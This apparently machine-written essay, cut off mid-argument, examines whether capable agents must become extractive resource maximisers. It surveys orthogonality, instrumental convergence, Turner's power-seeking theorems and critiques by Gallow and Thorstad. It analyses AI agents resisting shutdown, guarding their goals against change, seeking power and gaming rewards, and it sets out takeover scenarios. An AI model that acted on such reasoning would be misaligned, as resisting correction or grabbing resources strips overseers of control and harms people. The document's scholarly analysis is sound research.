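# Whether Intelligent Agents Must Become Extractive Maximisers

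## What does it mean to call extraction an attractor for intelligent agents?

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its makers wanted from it, will end up acquiring and using all the resources it can reach. Others answer that minds could take many forms, and that such acquisitive ones arise only under particular conditions. Nobody has built the machines in dispute yet, and most of the evidence comes from older fields, namely rational choice theory, games of cooperation and betrayal, the economics of fisheries and forests, and the history of human societies. The dispute depends on five terms that both sides tend to use loosely.

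An *agent* is a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to bring about, such as a person who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast. A *maximiser* is an agent that always picks the option scoring highest on one measure, with no level that counts as enough, such as a stamp collector who wants as many stamps as possible. *Extraction* means gaining by taking from others or by running down a stock, rather than by producing, tending or trading. Digging up a neighbour's potatoes is extraction, unlike growing or buying them. An *attractor* is a state that many starting points lead to and that small disturbances do not dislodge. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble, which rolls there from anywhere on the side and rolls back if nudged. The *design space* is the set of all agents that could exist, of which those built or evolved so far are a small part.

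An agent can maximise without extracting, like a runner who always wants a faster time but takes nothing from anyone. A burglar who stops once the rent is paid extracts without maximising. The worry about AI concerns the combination, *extractive maximisation*, which means maximising by acquiring and using up as many resources as possible.

### Sebastian's claim

Stanley Sebastian (2026) argues in *Against Grabby Expansion* that extraction is optional. He argues against the idea that advanced civilisations expand to fill the galaxy, and against instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. He writes that "intelligence is a design space, not a single attractor" (section 8.1). Extractive maximisation occupies one region of that space, and he says two sets of conditions favour it.

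One set comes from game theory. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how one player in a certain repeated game can hold the other to the smaller share of the gains. Sebastian reads later research as showing that this works only when there are two players with limited memory, only one of them adapts, the victim cannot leave, and the two differ in power or in the timescale on which they act. He also lists situations where extraction wins: one-off encounters, large anonymous markets, unequal power, and shared resources whose users face no sanctions. The other set is institutional. He follows the economic historians Deirdre McCloskey and Joel Mokyr in arguing that markets are ancient, but that explosive modern growth needed particular norms, such as respect for commerce and the habits of open science. He concludes that extraction is "an engineered outcome".

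That conclusion goes further than Sebastian's lists support. Very unequal encounters, such as a fox meeting a hen, happen without anyone engineering them. He also concedes that his four settings describe much of modern global capitalism, so they could be a small share of the possible conditions and still cover most actual agents.

Support for the claim has to come from the work Sebastian cites, because his paper has little authority of its own. He published it himself, and in version 13, dated April 2026, he still refers to acceptance as a future event. He developed the paper in long dialogue with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which helped to generate arguments, find literature and draft prose. He says he checked the citations against the originals and corrected several misattributions from earlier drafts.

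### The prisoner's dilemma

The game behind the first set of conditions is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first player's score given first, the outcomes are these:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
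| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting scores more either way, so the first player gains nothing by predicting the second's choice. Suppose the second player cooperates with probability *p*. The first player then averages 3*p* by cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, by defecting. The difference is *p* + 1, which is always at least one point. The same reasoning applies to the second player, so both defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

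Defecting on a cooperator is a simple model of taking from others. The defector's score rises from 3 to 5 and the victim's falls from 3 to 0, so their combined score drops by one point.

Players in the one-shot game can escape mutual defection by having different goals, but not by being more intelligent, since their reasoning is already complete. Suppose each player values the other's points at a fraction *w* of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation wins once *w* exceeds two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so cooperation wins once *w* exceeds one quarter. Above two thirds, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. Such players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs in the table no longer match what they want. Whether an intelligent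 agent extracts therefore depends on what it cares about as well as on its setting, and Sebastian's two sets of conditions cover only the setting.

### Three things called extraction

The dilemma models only one of the things people mean by extraction. A burglar takes from others, leaving them with less. A farmer who pumps a well faster than rain refills it depletes a stock, and the loser may be the farmer, ten years later. A prospector who stakes a claim on empty land acquires something nobody owns, and perhaps nobody loses. Under the definition above, such acquisition is extraction only when it leaves others short or uses something up. The three often occur together (a gold miner on unclaimed land both acquires and depletes), but an argument about one need not apply to the others.

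Sebastian's own argument goes wrong here. Press and Dyson's result concerns a player who extorts a partner, but the civilisations Sebastian has in mind expand into mostly empty space. A lifeless planet has no partner to extort, so the narrowness of the result is no reason to expect an agent to leave the planet alone. Conversely, a proof that most agents would like more resources does not show that they would rob anyone to get them, since they might trade.

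### How much room there is

The idea of a space of minds goes back to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman, a British computer scientist and philosopher. Philip Ball (2022), in *The Book of Minds*, quotes its central instruction to stop looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without: "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". Sloman expected the space to have many extremes and many gaps, ranging from thermostats through amoebae to people, and he wanted researchers to map it by what each system can and cannot do. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes the minds that evolved on Earth, any that live elsewhere, those that evolution could have produced but never did, and every AI that someone might build.

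Sweeping statements about a space that large are risky. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, gives a numerical argument for this. Among all minds that a million bits can specify, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 chances for "some mind has property P" to be true and for "no mind has property P" to be false. The entry acknowledges that this argument is generic. Having more possible minds also doesn't help if P contradicts itself. For example, no mind can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

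The argument counts against the claim that *every* capable mind must take all it can, but it doesn't show that such minds are rare. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many of them. If so, "one region of the space" has no definite size until someone decides how to weight the designs.

A design space can have a single attractor, so the two ideas don't conflict as Sebastian's slogan suggests. The space is a set of possible designs, and an attractor is where a process moving through that set tends to settle. A marble can be placed anywhere in a bowl, but it comes to rest at the bottom. Evidence of several attractors would help Sebastian, and Sloman's later work suggests there may be several. Sloman paired the space of designs with a space of niches, meaning sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. He expected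 no single "right" architecture, because different niches suit different designs and most comparisons end in trade-offs. His evidence was biological diversity, which is good evidence as long as the niches stay separate, but weaker if one kind of agent can move into all of them.

### Many ends, and the question of means

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He based the thesis on how large the space of possible minds is. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours in that space, with nearly identical brains, and they seem vastly different only because we are used to comparing humans with humans. He allowed some exceptions.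 A very dim system may be unable to hold complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Arbital's entry distinguishes two strengths of the thesis. In the weak form, an agent that pursues paperclips is possible. In the strong form, building such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. In the supporting thought experiment, rich aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip they produce. People would have no special trouble planning how to make paperclips, so, the argument goes, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have none either.

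People in AI safety mostly cite the orthogonality thesis against the hope that a sufficiently clever machine will turn out kind. According to Arbital, the thesis also contradicts the claim that any AI, however built, will come to pursue only its own survival as a final end. If the thesis holds, intelligence doesn't require greed for its own sake any more than it requires kindness, and a brilliant agent could have the final goal of keeping one lake at its present level.

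The orthogonality thesis is about an agent's final goals, but extraction is usually a means to a goal. An agent that wants its lake left alone might decide that it is safest to own the river, the farms upstream and the town that drinks from it. The thesis doesn't settle whether most goals would give an agent reason to extract in this way.

*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* grants that the thesis may be right but objects to how confidently people in effective altruism hold it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that readers move from "any pairing is possible" to "intelligence tells you nothing about motives". It reports two small polls by its author. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical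 possibility. The samples are tiny, as the author acknowledges, but readers do make this error, and defenders of non-extractive minds can make it as easily as anyone.

### Four claims and three routes

"Intelligence need not be extractive" can mean any of four things:

1. Capable agents that do not extract are possible.
2. The processes that actually build agents can reach them.
3. They stay as they are when they reflect on themselves.
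4. They survive competition with agents that do extract.

The first is the easiest. Sebastian's example is the slime mould *Physarum*, which finds short paths through a maze by spreading out and then withdrawing from unproductive channels. He calls this an existence proof of intelligence without expansion, and it is one for a very modest level of intelligence. For more intelligent agents, the case rests mainly on orthogonality, together with a goal that restricts the agent's means as well as its ends.

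On the second claim, Bostrom says explicitly that a design can be logically possible without being easy to build in practice, and he expected simple goals like counting grains of sand to be easier to install than anything resembling human values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* offers a reason for more hope. Nearly all developers want an AI that people can live with, so if aiming for one is about as easy as aiming for anything else, they will mostly build that kind.

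Philosophers disagree most directly about how reflection affects an agent's goals. Arbital's entry gives the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill. He would refuse because he judges the pill by his current values, and a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become benevolent for the same reason. The argument implies that gentle goals are as stable as harmful ones. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object, as Sebastian reports their view, that the case for dangerous superintelligence needs an agent able to revise its goals, while orthogonality needs one whose goals stay fixed, and no agent can be both. The pill example seems to answer part of this objection, since an agent can be able to change its goals but see no reason to. Bostrom lists cases where it would have a reason, such as when partners will deal only with an agent whose goals they can inspect and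 trust. An agent can also change its conduct while keeping its goals. For example, the guardian of the lake can keep its purpose and still find, on reflection, a reason to buy the town.

The fourth claim could fail even if the other three hold. A restrained agent might be possible, buildable and entirely stable, yet still lose everything to a greedier one.

To call extraction an attractor is to say that something pushes agents towards it, which could be reasoning, training or selection. In *reasoning*, a single agent thinks about its goals and sees that taking more would serve them. In *training*, the procedure that shapes an agent rewards taking, so the habit forms even if nobody intended it and the agent never reasoned its way there. In *selection*, agents that take more grow or multiply while the others dwindle, so the population becomes more extractive even if no individual changes. Theorems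 about rational choice bear on reasoning, the behaviour of trained systems bears mainly on training, and the evidence on selection comes from evolution, markets and contests between strategies.

Sebastian's confidence varies across these routes more than his slogan suggests. He thinks the reasoning route works only for idealised agents that nobody builds, and he answers the selection route with a simulation of civilisations in which he set the costs himself. On the training route, he concedes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, converges on ways of gaming the reward that resemble the extraction he deplores. The routes can also conflict. For example, a firm might train its trading agent to leave rivals alone and then lose its customers to a firm that did not.

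## Do most goals give an agent a reason to acquire resources?

The best-known argument for the reasoning route is that energy, materials and computing power help with almost any project, so an agent that plans ahead will want more of them whatever its goals. Omohundro (2008) gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", even if their goals were harmless. He expected them to try to survive, gather resources and improve themselves. He thought that as they improved themselves, they would turn their goals into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score.

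Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so his claim allows for an agent deliberately built without the tendency. Bostrom took up the idea in 2012 but disliked the word because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people generally have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive.

### Bostrom's argument

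Bostrom named five things that would serve a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping those goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. His argument for resources has four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal that reaches some way into the future.
2. More resources would improve its chances of achieving that goal.
3. The resources would cost the agent less than they are worth to it.
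4. The agent is intelligent enough to see this.

If all four hold, the agent has a reason to acquire resources, and Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably try to.

He defends the second premise by asking what a very advanced agent could do with spare matter and energy. It could build faster computers, backup copies of itself or stronger defences. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the galaxy to plan for that planet and guard it. He argues that even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use more resources to check and recheck the count. Each check adds less certainty than the last, so the agent continues only if it doesn't need the resources for anything else that matters to it and no other action scores higher. The example also assumes that the agent acts on every expected gain, however tiny, and whether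 a rational agent must do so is a separate question.

Bostrom concedes the most on the third premise. He expects expansion to require far fewer resources once an agent can build a probe that copies itself, since one successful launch could then settle much of the observable universe, if it is uninhabited. Impatience wouldn't stop the expansion, because an agent that cares little about gains far in the future also cares little about the resources that future launches would use. But an agent without such technology may gain too little from expansion to justify the resources it takes, and a latecomer may find that others already hold everything within reach. Bostrom also admits that rivals of similar power complicate his examples in ways that nobody fully understands. Sometimes even a useful thing isn't worth the resources needed to maintain it, as with the sea squirt larva, which digests part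 of its own brain after fixing itself permanently to a rock.

### Counting reward functions

Bostrom's argument uses examples, and a critic can always reply with a goal that doesn't fit. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to count goals instead in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at a conference in 2021. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite list of states and fixed probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns points to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most points. A point that is *t* steps away counts as γ^*t* points now, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

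Suppose an agent must choose between two roads. The left road leads to state A, where the agent stays for good. The right road leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to B, C or D and stay there. The agent is patient, so only the final state matters to it. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state has a one in four chance of having the highest reward. Going left is best only when A has the highest reward, so going right is optimal for three quarters of the reward functions. With *n* end states on the right and one on the left, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1).

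The theorem holds even if rewards aren't random. An agent that gets 4 points in A and 3, 2 and 1 in the other states should go left. There are 24 ways to reassign those four numbers to the four states. A gets the 4 in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent should go right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, then at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second, whatever numbers you start with. They prove this by swapping rewards. In the example, whenever going left is better, exchanging A's reward with B's makes going right better.

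The result requires that the agent follow an optimal policy and have no other way into either set of options. For the result to cover agents with any discount factor γ, the copy has to match step by step, which few environments allow. For a perfectly patient agent, it is enough to compare the states, or loops of states, where it could end up, and many more environments meet the conditions.

The most important application for AI is shutdown, which designers often represent as a state that the agent can never leave, like A in the example. In Pac-Man, a player who turns towards a ghost dies and stays in a "game over" state, while the other direction leads to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal for a patient player to stay alive, including functions unrelated to the game's usual score.

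Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state, as the average over reward functions of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the best total the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the points for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can move in one step to either of two permanent homes has a power of 2/3, however patient the agent is. The junction in the example, with three homes, has a power of 3/4.

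The best policy doesn't always seek power in this sense. The paper gives a case where one road leads to three end states and a shorter road leads to two of the same three. The longer road gives the agent more power, but the shorter one is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because for those the best end state is one that the shorter road reaches sooner.

### Agents that are not optimal

No real agent is optimal, and few can see their whole world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops both requirements. Its result depends instead on whether the agent is retargetable, meaning that changing a setting can redirect its choice. In one example, a rule reads a number from 1 to 6, chooses A if the number is 1 and chooses B otherwise. The rule involves no planning, but changing the number from 1 to any other changes the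 choice from A to B, and five of the six settings produce B. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

The setting could be the reward function a developer gives to a training procedure, so this result is relevant to the training route as well as to reasoning. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner applied it to policies that learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. He warned that highly retargetable training could eventually produce agents that seek power over humans.

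Both results count settings, and such a count can serve as a forecast only if the settings are about equally likely. Turner and colleagues noted in the earlier paper that some reassignments of reward may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to write one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. They also cautioned that trained policies are rarely optimal, and that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

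### Useful to have and rational to pursue

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to an earlier step. *Instrumental divergence* (Gallow 2024) separates the claim that resources would be useful from the claim that pursuing them would be rational. Being a billionaire might help him with his goals, he writes, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Bostrom's third premise covers such drawbacks, and some of Gallow's colleagues have told him that a superintelligence would find them minor. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that the drawbacks are minor means assuming something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open.

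Gallow then tests the second claim directly. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that nobody knows anything about her desires. He represents those desires as a score for each possible world, or way things could turn out. He assigns the scores at random under three conditions: every world has the same expected score, a score is as likely to be a given amount above the expected score as below it, and the score of one world is independent of the score of any other.

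If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the options are. For example, she is as likely to prefer robbing a bank as leaving it alone.

With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others, because some leave more to chance. She values an option by averaging her scores for the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. An option with one certain result keeps that world's score, which may be extreme, while an option with many possible results tends to average out towards the middle. If the scores follow a bell curve, the spread in an option's value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds and 0.5 for four equally likely worlds. Options with a wider spread come top more often, and bottom more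 often too. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses the act that leaves least to chance with a probability of about 38 per cent, and the other two with probabilities of about 33 and 29 per cent, which is a small difference from equal odds of 33 per cent each.

He also proves that each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. The bound holds because each act has an even chance of beating any single rival. Beating one rival suggests that the act has a high score, which makes it more likely to beat the next, so its chance of beating all *n* − 1 rivals is at least 1/2^(*n*−1).

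Sia's second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new ones that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them lets her pick whichever of two outcomes she currently prefers, while changing them leads to a single third outcome. If the values she currently assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better option in two cases out of three.

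*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so has not failed to take the means to any goal it has. They may be right about what counts as irrational. But before deciding, Sia scores whole worlds, including what happens after her desires change, so she will still usually turn the new desires down.

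The third bias is towards options that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the first only one time in five. This example works like the fork, and Gallow and Turner agree about it, but they differ over what it implies for survival and power. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that brings the same choice again if she lives. Roulette gives her more possible choices later, so random desires make her more likely to choose it than the safe option.

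### Caring about how things come about

The answer depends largely on whether an agent's desires cover only the final result or also how it is reached. Suppose an agent can build a house with its own tools, or take the neighbour's tools as well and then build a house, a shed or a boat. If it cares only about what it ends up with, taking the tools can never make it worse off, because it can still build the house. Gallow allows Sia to care about the whole course of events, so she can value a house built with stolen tools differently from one built with her own. That gives four possible worlds, and she leaves the neighbour's tools alone in only one of them, so the odds are three to one that taking them is best. The extra choices still favour taking the tools, but doing so can now make her worse off. If the stolen tools allowed only one project, such as a larger house, the odds would be even.

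Gallow thinks real decisions are like this. An agent that mainly wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to conquer anyone.

Gallow gives any two complete plans even odds of being the better one, but most of the best plans could still share a first step. If nearly every ambitious plan begins with getting better technology, an agent with random desires may well begin there too. Replying to a critic online, Gallow accepted that Sia would lean towards an early step that opened up many plans. But he said she would also lean away from those plans if they were less predictable, and he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

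### Compared with what, and how much?

Three other philosophers find gaps in the thesis that don't depend on random desires. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. He considers two accounts, one based on probability and one on how well the action fits the goal, and argues that accepting either undermines Bostrom's alarming conclusion. The question is fair, because an action makes a goal more likely only compared with some alternative. Buying up the river makes the lake safer than doing nothing would, but perhaps less safe than a treaty with the town would. So an agent can have a reason to prefer buying the river to doing nothing without having a reason to buy it.

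Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that agents will seek power, but concludes that it may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. A shipyard gives more power than a library to an agent with cargo to move, but less to one with a theorem to prove. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which are the ones people fear. One reason is that an agent that controls everything has both the shipyard and the library, so the two don't need to be ranked.

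Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how much power an agent would pursue. He distinguishes three claims: that certain things would help with many goals, that many agents will probably pursue those things, and that they will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

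One of his three objections to Turner's theorem is that a tendency to resist shutdown explains why an agent that already wants to rule people would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to rule them.

The counts also depend on how someone draws up the list of states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the same way, splitting A into ten states with separate rewards would make the left road best for ten reward functions out of 13. A defender can say that a sensible agent would treat ten ways of sitting still as one. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but he points out that accepting it means abandoning the counting argument, and with it the reason for thinking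 that agents avoid shutdown.

His last objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He compares helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, with robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit a crime.

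### Are trained goals like random ones?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the thesis that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare an AI's goals to drivers' destinations, which vary widely although almost every driver has to stop for fuel. They expect a superintelligence to care about anything from a hundred to ten million strange things. At least some of these goals would be open-ended, so more resources would always help to fulfil them. They conclude that the superintelligence would prefer not to share the universe and would want to prevent people from building rivals. They say "almost any goal" deliberately, because they accept that an AI could care deeply about humans.

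The argument that most goals give an agent a reason to acquire resources is stronger if the agent has many preferences. If it has a hundred, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, but one open-ended preference is enough to give the agent a use for everything it can get. However, the agent also has a hundred chances of caring about something that taking resources would harm, such as the people who live where the resources are. Whether it takes them depends on which preference is stronger when they conflict, and the number of preferences doesn't determine that.

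Gallow's random sampling doesn't describe such an agent. His third condition makes the scores of different worlds independent, so you can't infer Sia's view of a world with 1,001 paperclips from her view of one with 1,000. Few things that people would call goals work like that. Goals usually have a direction, such as more paperclips or fewer deaths, and an agent that always wants more of something physical can use more matter. By including every set of desires, however disordered, Gallow makes resources look less useful than they would be to an agent with that kind of goal. When critics object to his way of spreading probabilities over desires, he asks which one they would use instead, and nobody in this dispute has supplied a good one.

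Trained goals are not random draws, so training is the obvious place to look for a better distribution. Gallow mentions early in his paper that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do it, but sets the point aside for the sake of argument. The known failures also resemble what the trainers rewarded. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and cut down the forest when researchers moved the agent elsewhere. He uses these cases to argue that failures come from very simple systems, and that nobody has seen a failure large enough to support fears of catastrophe.

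The cases also count against relying on random sampling. Neither agent reasoned its way from an innocent goal to the usefulness of resources. One had learned to gather for its own sake and the other to run down a stock, because training rewarded those behaviours. A random draw would be a poor guide to either outcome, because it leaves out both the trainers' efforts to produce a considerate agent and the tasks that reward greed directly.

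### From keeping options open to taking from others

An agent at Turner's fork picks the road with more places to go, and it takes nothing from anyone by doing so. The three-quarters figure is the same whether that road leads to a new well or to a neighbour's. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they say they do not yet understand formally when, or why, power-seeking in their sense disempowers others.

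Gallow suggests that an agent might have fewer choices in a future without humanity, because other decision-makers keep presenting it with new choices. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with countries, which may seek power without wiping out every competitor because they may care at least a little about people in other countries.

How much an agent must care about others to leave their resources alone depends on the stakes. Suppose it gains *g* by taking something whose owner loses *h*, and it counts the owner's loss at a fraction *w* of its own. It then has a reason to take when *g* is greater than *wh*. On an empty planet *h* is zero, so any gain is reason enough. Where people live, *h* may be enormous, and even a small *w* can hold the agent back. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to people, which means that *w* is zero and any gain is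 reason enough even where people live. Resistance or the loss of a trading partner can make taking less worthwhile, even for an indifferent agent. If an agent is strong enough to ignore both, only *w* can restrain it.

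## Must a rational agent be a maximiser, and what else could it be?

An agent can have a reason to take more resources and not act on it. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips keeps recounting them only because it acts on every expected gain, however small. An agent that ignored tiny gains would count once and stop. Many writers on AI risk have doubted that a highly rational agent could ignore such gains. They rely on what they call coherence arguments, according to which a clever trader can get an agent to throw away things it values unless the agent maximises something.

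### A money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the associate post to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each brings more prestige for slightly less money. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays so much more, so her preferences form a cycle.

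The dean charges her $20 for each of three swaps: from the full professorship to the assistant post, from that to the associate post, and from that back to the full professorship. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps as long as her preferences stay the same.

She could escape by thinking ahead. If she knows all three offers are coming, she can see that taking the associate post will end with her paying for the full professorship. So she stops at the assistant post, having paid $20 for something she prefers. Gustafsson answers with a different sequence of offers, in which the dean first asks for $20 to settle on the full professorship at once. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post for nothing, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. If she turns down all three offers, she keeps the full professorship without paying.

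She works backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant post because she prefers it to the full professorship. At the offer before, she is therefore choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate one. So if she refuses to pay at the start, she will end up as an associate professor. She would rather be a full professor with $20 less, so she pays, although refusing three times would have kept her the same contract for free. She could resolve in advance to refuse everything, but then at the last offer she would have to turn down a post she prefers to the one she has. Gustafsson rejects this solution.

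Omohundro applied the argument to machines. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself would notice such a circle and remove it, along with any other flaw that leaves it worse off, until it became an *expected-utility maximiser*. This kind of agent gives each possible outcome a score, called its utility. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. For example, an even chance of outcomes worth 10 and 0 has a total of 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain outcome worth 4.

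### Four conditions on preferences

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this description exactly when they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as milk, it likes tea at least as much as milk.
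- *Independence.* If it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a ticket with a one in ten chance of the apple to an otherwise identical ticket with a one in ten chance of the banana.
- *Continuity.* Suppose it prefers a holiday to staying at home, and staying at home to breaking a leg. Some risk of a broken leg is then small enough that it would still go on holiday, and some risk is large enough that it would stay at home.

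*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this theorem establishes which agents look like maximisers, but not that other agents would lose money or be worse off in some other way. Showing that they would requires a money pump for each condition, and money pumps rest on assumptions that a critic can deny. Gustafsson defends the first three conditions with money pumps, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is close to a money pump.

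An agent that breaks the continuity condition can seek more resources than one with an ordinary goal, even though it might look safe. Suppose an agent would never accept any risk of killing someone, whatever it stood to gain. It would pay a penny to remove a risk of one in a million, and another penny to remove a risk of one in a billion. Each payment gets it something it cares about, so it never suffers a certain loss. But nearly everything an agent can do, including driving to work, carries some tiny risk of killing someone. If the agent puts reducing that risk ahead of everything else, it always has a use for more resources, because it can always make the risk a little smaller.

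### Options that an agent cannot compare

The essay concentrates on completeness. Its example is someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may well have no preference even with the dollar added. The essay calls this a *preferential gap*. No expected-utility maximiser can have one, because if the egg and the album had equal scores, the egg with the dollar would have to score higher than the album.

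A trader might try to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Her preferences don't require her to make either swap, though. The essay suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Since she gave up the egg and the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. If her firm preferences contain no circles, and she knows what offers are coming and plans ahead, this policy protects her from every money pump of this type without making her act against any preference.

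Gustafsson would object that the egg with the dollar is no longer available by the second swap, and that a rational agent should consider only what it can still get. He may be right about what rationality requires. The argument about AI, however, is a forecast that agents will repair themselves because their flaws leave them worse off. An agent that remembers what it turned down keeps its dollar, so it has nothing to repair. The essay adds that Gustafsson's pumps for the other conditions assume completeness, and that Omohundro overlooked it in his original derivation.

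*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an article written in a training programme for alignment researchers, turns a similar policy into a formal rule. The agent sets aside any plan that is worse than another it could have followed, and picks freely among the rest. The article proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when outcomes depend on chance. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time, using the example of someone who can't compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari.

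One worry is that an agent's refusals accumulate until it has in effect ranked everything and become a maximiser. The article answers with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, you can predict where it will end up, but you shouldn't conclude that it prefers hay. When options appear that an agent never foresaw, some of the gaps in its preferences can close in practice. The article proves a limit on this for agents whose options fall into separate groups and who can compare options only within a group. However many choices such an agent makes, it will still pick arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups.

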